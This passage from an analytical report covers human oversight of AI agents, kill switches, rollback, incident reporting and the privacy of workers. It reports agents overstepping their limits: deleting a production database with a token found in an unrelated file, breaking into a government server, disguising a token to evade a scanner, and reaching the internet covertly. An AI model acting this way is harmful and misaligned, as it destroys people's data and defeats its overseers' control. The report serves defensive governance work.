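Many governance frameworks call for a person to make the final decision when AI is used in high-risk settings, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight in such settings. The argument is that no test before release can reveal everything an agent might do, and a person may know something the agent does not. For example, a purchasing manager may remember that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. A person can also reject an irreversible action before the agent takes it, whereas auditors can only explain it afterward.

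The opposing argument is that a supervisor's signature can reassure people even when no one has checked the work. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that supervisors should instead be able to intervene when it matters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells agents and fewer approvals make them more useful to customers, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approves each reply, she may as well write them herself, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she learns about a breach of confidence after it has happened.

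They propose that she spend her effort before and after the agent's work. She writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a message to her, then inspects the results and revises the rules. She still steps in during the work, but under conditions she set beforehand.

Defenders of case-by-case review can reply that this moves the problem to writing the rules. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study struggled to say in advance what an agent needed to know, and some found that agents departed from their instructions anyway. Rules also miss problems that nobody foresaw, such as the pump maker's goods in transit. Baum and colleagues answer that the rules improve with each inspection, a reasonable answer for errors the firm can tolerate once.

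Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will get used to agents as they did to search engines, or that better tools will make review easy. A search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display seems to have done. Mitchell and colleagues want firms to keep human review and give reviewers time, training and a manageable workload.

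Much of the disagreement disappears when consequential decisions are considered separately from actions in general. If 0.8 percent of an agent's actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 200 actions a day will take one or two that need a person's decision, few enough for that person to consider carefully. The purchasing manager can do this for orders above $5,000.

Agents are hard to supervise when their ordinary work is irreversible. A customer service agent may send 500 emails a day, any of which could promise a refund the firm doesn't owe. Nobody can read them all carefully, and an employee who approves all 500 mainly serves as someone to blame for mistakes. The firm would do better to bar the agent from promising refunds above $50 and send those cases to a person. If it wants to count that person's approval as a safeguard, it should plant some bad refunds among the cases and measure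 how many the person stops.

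## Stopping agents, undoing their actions and reporting incidents

If neither the agent's limits nor the person reviewing the refund blocks a payment that the firm doesn't owe, the firm has to stop the agent from sending more, recover what it can and tell the people affected. It should act quickly, but stopping the agent abruptly can also cause damage, for example if the agent has taken a customer's payment but not yet placed the order.

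### Five ways to stop an agent

| Intervention | Who can trigger it | How fast it works | Half-finished work it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A fixed rule, a monitor or an approver | Before the action happens | One missing step, which the agent may try to get around |
| Pause a task | The user, her manager or a monitor | Seconds, usually once the current tool call ends | Quotes that expire; money reserved but not spent |
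| Revoke a credential | An IT administrator or whoever granted the authority | At the service's next check, or when the token expires if the service never checks | Jobs that stop between two systems; orders already accepted go ahead |
| Isolate a system | Security staff or the cloud provider | Minutes | Queued messages; human users lose the system too |
| Shut down a fleet | Senior managers for the firm's own agents; the host for all customers | Minutes to hours, and sub-agents may run on | Every task, at whatever stage it had reached |

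These speeds are rough because they depend on how a firm has set up its systems. Refusing one action disrupts the least, but the agent may look for another route, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised an access token to get it past a scanner. Several refusals in a row should therefore pause the agent, as they do in Claude Code's auto mode. The firm should also choose safe stopping points beforehand. If the purchasing agent stops after ordering bearings but before emailing the warehouse, the bearings will arrive with no shelf cleared for them.

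Revoking a credential works even on an agent that ignores an instruction to stop, because the ordering system will reject the agent's orders. The program keeps running, though, and may hold other credentials. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised a related problem: isolating one machine may not contain an agent, because it can reach many tools and services. The pump maker would have to cancel every credential that the faulty copy and its sub-agents hold, which it can do quickly only if it already has a list. Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that responds to customers' security incidents, advises firms to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production systems, and what they could lose by doing nothing.

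A firm that can't tell which agents or users are the problem may have to stop all of them. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that poor visibility can lead to excessive system-wide suspension. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

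Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It therefore makes sense to let software refuse actions and pause tasks by itself. People should usually decide whether to isolate a shared system or shut down a fleet of agents, since they can weigh the harm this would cause.

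### How much there is to examine

The number of actions a firm has to examine after a failure is

*N* = *r* × *t*,

where *r* is the rate at which the agent acts and *t* is the time until someone detects the problem and stops it. An agent that makes 200 payments an hour for six hours leaves 1,200 payments to examine. Perhaps only 12 of them are wrong, but the firm doesn't know which 12.

| Safeguard | Payments to examine | Work at three minutes each |
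|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 60 hours |
| Limit of 50 payments an hour | 300 | 15 hours |
| Detection and stop within 30 minutes | 100 | 5 hours |
| Both | 25 | 1 hour 15 minutes |

A rate limit is easier to guarantee than quick detection, because it restricts how much an agent can do even when nobody has noticed a problem. A good log can further reduce the number of actions the firm has to review. If the log shows that the errors began when someone changed the agent's instructions at noon, the firm can leave the morning's payments alone.

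The formula measures the clean-up, not the damage, and it helps little when a single action, such as deleting a database, does all the harm. In such cases, it matters more whether the firm can still reverse the action.

### Four kinds of rollback

Rollback means undoing an agent's action or restoring the state that preceded it. The simplest method is to restore a snapshot, which is a copy of a system at one moment. If the pump maker copies its stock database at 9:00 and the agent corrupts it at 15:00, the firm can restore the 9:00 copy. But it then loses the correct entries from those six hours, including those its staff made, and has to re-enter them from the log.

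A staged commit holds an agent's changes outside the live system until someone approves them as a group. The agent might prepare 40 changes to a price list, and the manager would see the old and new prices side by side before any change took effect. This prevents damage instead of repairing it, but it depends on the manager noticing a wrong price.

With delayed settlement, the agent's action takes effect only after a waiting period. Suppose each of the 200 payments the agent makes every hour settles four hours later. When the firm detects the problem at the end of the sixth hour, the 400 payments from the first two hours have already settled, but it can still cancel the other 800. The drawback is that honest suppliers also wait four hours for their money.

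When none of these is available, the firm can take a new action that offsets the old one, such as sending the surplus bearings back. Engineers call this a compensating transaction. It rarely restores everything, and each completed step needs its own remedy, so the log must show which steps the agent completed.

| Action | How to undo it | When that stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a database | Restore a separate backup | When the last good backup expires, or if the agent can delete backups too |
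| Order for bearings | Cancel it | When the supplier ships |
| Payment | Cancel it | At settlement; after that the recipient has to cooperate |
| Email promising a refund | Send a correction | Immediately, if the customer has read and relied on it |
| Password sent to an outsider | Replace the password | The outsider keeps anything copied before the change |
| Pump drawings sent to a competitor | Nothing | Immediately |

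Approval rules for disclosing information should be among the strictest in any policy, because a firm can't take back a drawing once a competitor has seen it. Reversing a deletion, the first row of the table, is also less certain than the table suggests. It depends on where the backups are stored and which route the agent used to delete the data, as a small software company found out in April 2026.

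### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday, 24 April 2026, PocketOS founder Jer Crane was using Cursor, a commercially available coding agent, for ordinary business. Cursor was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data still seemed lost. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway gave the company's account after it had recovered the data, and the two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

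| What happened | What would have broken the link |
|---|---|
| The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. Its credentials didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. | A rule, enforced outside the model, that a failed login pauses the task |
| It searched for access and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. | No long-lived tokens in files the agent can read |
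| PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. | A token limited to the staging project |
| The agent sent one deletion command, which hit a production volume. | Strict separation of staging from production |
| Railway's programming interface (API) obeyed at once. | Confirmation through a separate channel, or a waiting period |
| The volume's backups disappeared too. | Backups in another place, under another credential |
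| More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. | A tested recovery procedure with a promised time limit |

The deletion took nine seconds. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was at his computer when it happened and then began getting texts because systems were going down. He alerted Railway within ten minutes. Meanwhile, he restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

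When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but an agent's account of itself is weak evidence of why it acted. The reply does illustrate that written rules alone don't restrain an agent, since PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own instructions both prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested.

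The two companies disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. He added that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Each side had a reason to stress the other's mistakes. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery. The recovery supports Railway's claim about the offsite copies, but on the Saturday nobody could tell Crane that they were usable.

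Railway already had a waiting period, one of the safeguards on the list, but only for deletions made through its website. Customers had 48 hours to reverse those, while deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. A Railway employee confirmed this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, replying to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. So the waiting period covered the route that people used but not the one that agents were likely to use. Railway extended the 48 hours to the API in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. With that waiting period in place, Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough to reverse the deletion.

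Delaying deletion can confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon complained to Railway that deletions weren't working and kept repeating them, because the volumes stayed visible during the 48-hour delay. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the system should mark these volumes as scheduled for deletion.

### The Medicare portal

The victim in the PocketOS case knew within minutes, but when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, nobody noticed for almost two months. The government learned of it a month after OpenAI did.

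Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal rather than commercially deployed, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found the episode while reviewing training and evaluation runs.

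| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
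| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to report it. The slow detection is partly excusable because the review covered billions of runs. The delay in reporting is much harder to defend, because OpenAI already knew which server was vulnerable and others could have been exploiting the same weakness. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

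The Australian side was slow as well. Its systems never detected the intrusion, and OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for a day and a half. The email disclosed that an agent had already got in, but it described the problem as a "security vulnerability", which usually means only that somebody could. That wording probably added to the delay.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors tests in real time and raises an alarm when a model uses the internet unexpectedly. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he said these measures enabled OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. This is a single case described by the company itself, but it suggests that much of the earlier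 delay was avoidable.

### Delays at other laboratories

Anthropic and Google also had long delays in 2026. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, collects the figures.

| Company | Incident | Delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July | 72 days | Until detection |
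| OpenAI | Medicare portal | 83 days | Until notice to the victim |
| Google | Gemini breached three companies in May | About four months | Until Google confirmed it |

The article gives 84 days for OpenAI, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. More importantly, the three delays end at different events, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's delay until detection was 54 days, shorter than Anthropic's.

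These incidents also happened during training or evaluation, as did the roughly 30 that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, according to the article. In some of Anthropic's tests, the machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Agents in such tests often run with fewer safeguards than commercial products, so a buyer can't use the incidents to estimate how often a purchasing agent will break into something. The number of disclosures isn't a reliable basis for that estimate either, because a laboratory that searches its records thoroughly will find more to disclose.

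Long delays can also lead to lost evidence. The TechRadar article gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. A victim with that policy would have had two days left before losing the records when Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability, and in the Google case the records would already have been deleted.

### What to report, and to whom

A useful incident report lets its recipient search logs, change passwords or warn customers, which they often have to do without knowing anything about the agent.

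| Content | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| Times of the first action, the detection and the stop, with time zone | Search the right part of its own logs |
| Agent instance, model version and network addresses | Separate the agent's traffic from everyone else's |
| The task, the mandate and what the agent did beyond them | Judge whether this was a mistake, an attack or an agent exceeding its authority |
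| Systems, data and credentials involved | Close the hole, replace passwords, warn people |
| Anything left behind, such as files, accounts or sub-agents | Remove it |
| What the sender has undone and what nobody can undo | Plan repairs |
| Facts still uncertain, evidence kept, a named contact | Ask questions and expect an update |

A firm should send its first incident report before it knows the full facts. If a pump maker's agent has sent one supplier's prices to another, the first supplier needs to know that day, even if the cause takes weeks to find. The firm should tell its own security staff first, then the affected parties and the agent's host, which may have other customers with the same fault. It should then tell the authorities if the law requires it or a crime may have occurred.

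NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety lessons among developers, researchers and governments. Near misses are better suited to the exchange, because they need no emergency response but others can learn from them.

Reports can also get lost inside a company. In late May 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was. The security team had also rebuilt the affected software store, and the evaluations resumed. The rebuild was a reasonable repair, but it wiped the message board and with it evidence of how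 the agents had been communicating.

With enough access, outside investigators can find what a company overlooks or prefers not to mention. OpenAI brought in researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for the Hugging Face case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms, which limited the review to about one week of events and a few days on site.

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

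Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including mandatory reports within a fixed time, although HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it is still unclear how long that will be. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. That seems wise, because a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has less reason to search billions of old runs.

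### The NIST, NSA and CISA practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) where others use "AI".

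They centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident it may be the target. If an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a supplier's quote, the agencies don't count this as an SI control incident, because they consider the agent to have been instructed.

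Much of the advice applies to the cases above. Laboratories should limit agents to approved network addresses, keep evidence before they clean up, and pause similar agents along with the one that misbehaved. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. Before restarting agents, a laboratory should check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A developer that retrains the model should also avoid making future misconduct harder to detect, because a model penalised only for what the monitor caught might learn to evade the monitor.

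However, a list of approved addresses might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because an agent researching medical spending has a legitimate reason to visit a Medicare statistics page. The laboratory would also have needed a gateway that could distinguish requests for statistics from attempts to take over the server.

The Mitiga executive objects that the practices are written for the laboratories, although about half of the 30 disclosed incidents affected outsiders. None of the outside organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected. He also points out that the monitoring advice covers the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the PocketOS token is an example of why monitoring accounts and tokens matters.

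He is right about the audience, though the agencies do ask laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. These outsiders have no power to insist on this, and no instructions for what to do when the notice arrives. The exclusion of prompt injection is easier to defend, since existing guidance on cyberattacks already applies, but a firm whose data has leaked needs much the same help whether or not prompt injection caused the leak. NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide to cover AI, possibly with a part on malfunctions and unintended actions, and that guide would be a better place for advice to firms like the pump maker.

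Until then, the pump maker can ask its agent's host to agree by contract to give notice within 48 hours, and it can keep its own logs for a year. It also needs an incident-report address that someone checks every day. The purchasing manager could test it by sending a fake report on a Friday evening and seeing when somebody calls her.

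## Privacy and the position of workers

The pump maker's log of its purchasing agent also records what the people who work with the agent do. It includes their instructions, corrections and other messages, the times they approve orders, and the mistakes they let through. Anyone who can read the log can therefore monitor the purchasing manager, even though the firm never decided to do so.

### One day in the purchasing agent's log

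On 14 May, the day of the duplicate order, her director could read entries like these.

| Time | Entry | What he might infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:41 | She logs in from a home connection | She avoids the office | She is on her way to a supplier |
| 10:58 | She approves the duplicate order, 16 minutes after the monitor held it | She is slow and careless | Her screen showed only the new order |
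| 11:20 | She tells the agent, for the third time this month, not to ask supplier C for quotes | She bears a grudge | The agent keeps losing the instruction |
| 12:05–13:50 | Four questions go unanswered | She takes long lunches | She is counting stock in the warehouse |
| 14:15 | She moves a delivery because of a hospital appointment | She is ill | She is driving her father there |
| 15:30 | She asks for help with an email to a colleague about overtime pay | She is stirring up discontent | The colleague asked her a question |
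| 21:47 | She approves an order by phone | She can't finish her work in the day | She supervises too many agents |

Few directors would have the patience to read hundreds of such entries, but software can now do it for them. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* explains a feature that lets an employer study how a team uses Claude. An administrator picks a team and a period of up to 28 days. Claude then reads a sample of the transcripts, sorts them by type of work, and lists sessions by cost with a one-paragraph summary of each. Anthropic announced on 28 October 2026 that the feature was generally available to large business customers, according to Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?*

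The feature is off by default, and showing employees' names requires a second setting. Even then, reports display "User" until a viewer chooses to reveal a name, and the system logs each reveal. Health, union activity and personal conversations appear only in aggregate. Infobae's *Anthropic revela que las empresas que usan Claude ya pueden leer* (2026) notes that personal sessions still count as "inefficiencies", although the employer sees only their number and cost.

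Anthropic also tells customers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions, but the software cannot stop a director from remembering what he read when he later judges an employee. Hiding names does little to protect privacy in a small team. If only one person at the pump maker buys bearings, a summary of a session about bearings identifies her.

Other tools measure individuals openly. Anthropic's dashboard for its coding agent, launched in 2025, reports each user's average daily spending and accepted lines of code, according to SD Times' *Anthropic’s Claude Code gets new analytics dashboard*. A developer who rejects the agent's bad code would have fewer accepted lines than one who accepts everything, so a firm that rewarded that number would encourage poor supervision. The purchasing manager has a similar reason to correct her agent less often if her director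 reads each correction as a sign of trouble. She could also move her work to a private account that the firm can't see.

### What monitoring does to workers

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 independent samples and reports the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

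| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 |

These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if monitoring made no difference. The correlation with stress was 0.16 in real workplaces but zero in laboratories, perhaps because a student doing a five-minute task, such as sorting pegs, has little to fear from the results. Where the monitoring system also gave workers feedback, the correlations were stronger, at 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with satisfaction.

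The performance result matters most to employers, because they usually monitor workers to improve performance. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found more stress whatever form the monitoring took. The two reviews draw on the same literature, so they aren't fully independent. An early draft by Ravid and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), had reported a small gain in task performance (0.11) from 26 samples. The 2022 paper's failure to find a gain suggests that such gains are fragile.

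The draft is still useful for its detail on how firms monitor. Workers had better attitudes when their employer was open about the monitoring (0.24) and when they had some control over it (0.24), and worse ones when it was more invasive (−0.17). An employer can change all three and still keep its logs.

None of this research studied monitoring through an AI agent's log. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centres. Applying the findings to the purchasing manager is therefore an inference that could be wrong. She may mind monitoring less than the workers studied, because the firm has a plausible reason to watch the agent, or she may mind it more, because a log of her typed instructions exposes her thinking in a way that a count of finished calls doesn't.

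More recent surveys don't settle this. IndustriALL's *Türkiye* suggests that stress among metalworkers there depended on whether a monitoring system singled them out, and barely on how many systems monitored them. Workers with handheld devices that issue work orders scored 2.72 on a five-point stress scale, compared with 2.43 for those without, while turnstiles made no such difference. However, the workers who carry these devices may have harder jobs. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) has the same limitation. It found more anxiety and more injuries among US workers who reported more intensive productivity monitoring, but dangerous, fast-paced workplaces may also monitor more.

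### Meta's recordings of its staff

Employers may also want records of their staff to build agents. In April 2026, Meta announced it would record employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models to use computers. The software also took periodic screenshots in selected programs, including Gmail and Meta's own AI assistant, according to Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff they could not opt out on company laptops. Meta was about to lay off roughly a tenth of its workforce, and some employees suspected they were training their replacements.

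More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's employee-tracking programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). In late June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the whole programme over security concerns. An internal leak had exposed the collected information across the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

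Meta had told its staff that it would control the data tightly and use it for nothing else. The leak would have exposed the staff even if every manager had meant to keep that promise. A firm can be sure it will not leak data only if it never collected the data or has already deleted it.

### Limits on intrusion and what they cost

The pump maker can restrict its log in several ways. Each makes some later investigation harder.

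| Limit | In the purchasing agent's log | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only what a stated purpose needs | Keep orders, quotes and checks; leave out private messages typed to the agent | Evidence in whatever the firm left out |
| Separate identities from events | Replace the manager's name with a code; a second person keeps the list of codes | Time, and the chance to notice a pattern in one person's conduct |
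| Keep personal data briefly | Delete staff messages after 120 days | The reasons behind an old order |
| Log access to the log | Record who looked up whom, and why | Secrecy, if the suspect can read the access record |
| Summarise | Give managers weekly totals instead of transcripts | Exact wording, including any hidden instruction |

The first limit works well when the firm has a narrow question. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a tool that finds agents employees run without approval. It collects the names of an agent's tools but not its activity log, and the name of the website the agent connects to but not the full address. The security team can learn that someone's unapproved agent has access to email, but has to ask the employee what it sent. In most cases, asking the employee is probably better than having the tool collect that information.

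It is harder to decide in advance what an investigation of the purchasing agent would need. The firm can't look for prompt injection without the full text of suppliers' quotes, but it rarely needs the manager's messages to her colleagues. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of monitoring that went beyond its stated purpose, argues for focusing on the people and conduct that create the risk. The pump maker could follow this by logging little about its staff from day to day and more once a monitor raises an alert. But the record will then be thinnest for the hours before the alert, which often contain the cause.

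Replacing names with codes protects people only if the group is large enough. In a purchasing department of one, the code identifies the employee. The pump maker would protect its workers better by giving the list of codes to an employee representative, who releases a name when the director states a reason in writing. Getting a name this way might take a day, so the firm needs an exception for emergencies, and somebody should check afterwards that each emergency was genuine.

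Deleting logs early to protect workers' privacy conflicts with security. A firm that deletes everything after 30 days would have no logs of a breach by the time a notice like OpenAI's Medicare email arrived, 83 days later. The firm can instead keep orders, quotes and tool calls for a year and staff messages for 120 days, and suspend deletion for any entry involved in a dispute.

Deleting text from an old entry in a hash chain looks like tampering. The firm can avoid this by storing the manager's message in a separate file and putting only a hash of it in the log, computed from the message plus a long random number. After the 120 days, the firm deletes the message and the number. The chain remains valid because the log entry hasn't changed. Many messages are short, so without the random number, someone could compute the hashes of "yes", "no" and "approve" and see which one matched. After deletion,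 an investigator can prove that the manager wrote something at 11:20 but can't recover what it was.

Summaries let managers avoid reading private conversations, but an AI model usually writes them and can make mistakes. For example, "Approved a duplicate order despite a warning" would be unfair to an employee whose screen never showed the earlier order. Summaries are good enough for planning a budget, but before disciplining anyone, a firm should check the original log entries and let the employee read them too.

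### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if she had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it.

Suppose the pump maker's director gives the purchasing manager eight agents. If each raises four three-minute questions an hour, she has 96 minutes of work every hour. She can spend less than two minutes on each question or leave 12 of the 32 waiting. One afternoon she approves an order she should have stopped. The agent's log records her name, the time and the word "approved", but not the director's decision in April to double the number of agents, because that decision never passed through an agent.

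This fits Elish's description closely. The manager had formal authority over the order but not the time to use it, while the director controlled the workload and does not appear in the evidence. Telling the manager to be more careful would not help, because that would take 96 minutes of work per hour.

The idea can also be used to excuse too much. If she supervised two agents, had both orders side by side on her screen and approved the second in two seconds, she could easily have avoided the mistake. The cases differ in whether she had the information, time and authority to act differently. Elish's evidence comes from high-profile accidents and their press coverage, which can show that people misplace blame but not how often it happens in an ordinary office.

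The firm could settle many such disputes by logging how many agents she was supervising and how many questions were waiting at each approval, as well as what her screen displayed. This makes the log more intrusive, because the queue length also measures her productivity. The extra data is still worth having, because it may be her only defence. A short retention period can therefore hurt an employee if the firm deletes evidence in her favour before she knows she needs it.

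### What unions and employers ask for

In *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), Austria's trade union federation, the ÖGB, responded to Anthropic's smart reports. The federation wants a ban on using AI for permanent monitoring of performance and behaviour, and wants workers to know what data their employer collects and why. It also wants works councils, which employees elect to represent them, to have a say before the employer buys the software. The timing matters because many of the limits above are much cheaper to choose at purchase than to add later.

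The European Trade Union Confederation asks for training and for a right to contest and reverse automated decisions, according to Politis' *«Εκτός ελέγχου» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στους χώρους εργασίας*.

Employers want to know what they get for their money, to protect confidential material and to avoid negotiating over every software update. In 2026 an Ontario arbitration board accepted a version of the last concern when it refused a union's request that hospitals give advance notice of any "anticipated" use of AI. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that the board thought the duty would be too "onerous" because AI is now in so much hospital equipment. That objection is fair for a duty covering every device with AI in it, but much weaker for notice of a specific use, such as an agent whose log records what named employees do.

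Some unions have won binding terms, although the agreements below deal with AI in general and were not written for agents.

- In Oakland, California, city workers feared that AI would lead to more monitoring and wrong judgements of their performance, and 94.1 percent voted to authorise a strike. They had demanded notice, information, bargaining rights and a guarantee that nobody would face dismissal or discipline because of AI. Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* reports a three-year deal under which the city retrains or reassigns people whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of dismissing them.
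- The Australian publisher Private Media agreed that a member of its editorial staff must oversee and sign off anything produced with AI, and that it will consult staff before adopting or changing its AI code. Mondaq's *Landmark agreement restricts AI use* notes that the agreement also bars the company from replacing editorial employees with AI.
- The Writers Guild of America's 2026 agreement provides for regular meetings at which studios discuss how they use generative AI and how they intend to, according to Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*.

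The Australian clause could backfire if the publisher sent one journalist 60 articles a day to sign. Workers who must sign off on work also need the right to refuse and the right to enough time to review it. Regular meetings like the Writers Guild's may suit agents better than a fixed list of permitted uses, since an agent can gain new tools several times during a three-year contract.

It is less certain whether the benefits of consultation outweigh its costs. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to generalise from, and the article uses them to argue for new legislation, but the result is some evidence against the common worry that consultation necessarily slows work down.

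Without waiting for a union to ask, the pump maker could agree with its staff on one page what the agent's log is for, who may read it and when the firm deletes it. The same page could cap the number of agents per supervisor and state that review is part of the job. It should also let the purchasing manager halt any agent she supervises without asking first. If she halts one in good faith and is wrong, the firm should bear the cost of the late bearings and leave the mistake out of her appraisal.

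## Supervising markets in which agents trade

The purchasing manager can halt her own agent, but not the agents that quote her prices. Suppose four bearing suppliers each use a pricing agent. Each agent stays within its mandate, logs everything accurately and earns its owner a healthy margin, yet the pump maker pays 40 percent more than it would if the four suppliers competed hard. No supplier's monitor raises an alert, because nothing has gone wrong for any supplier.

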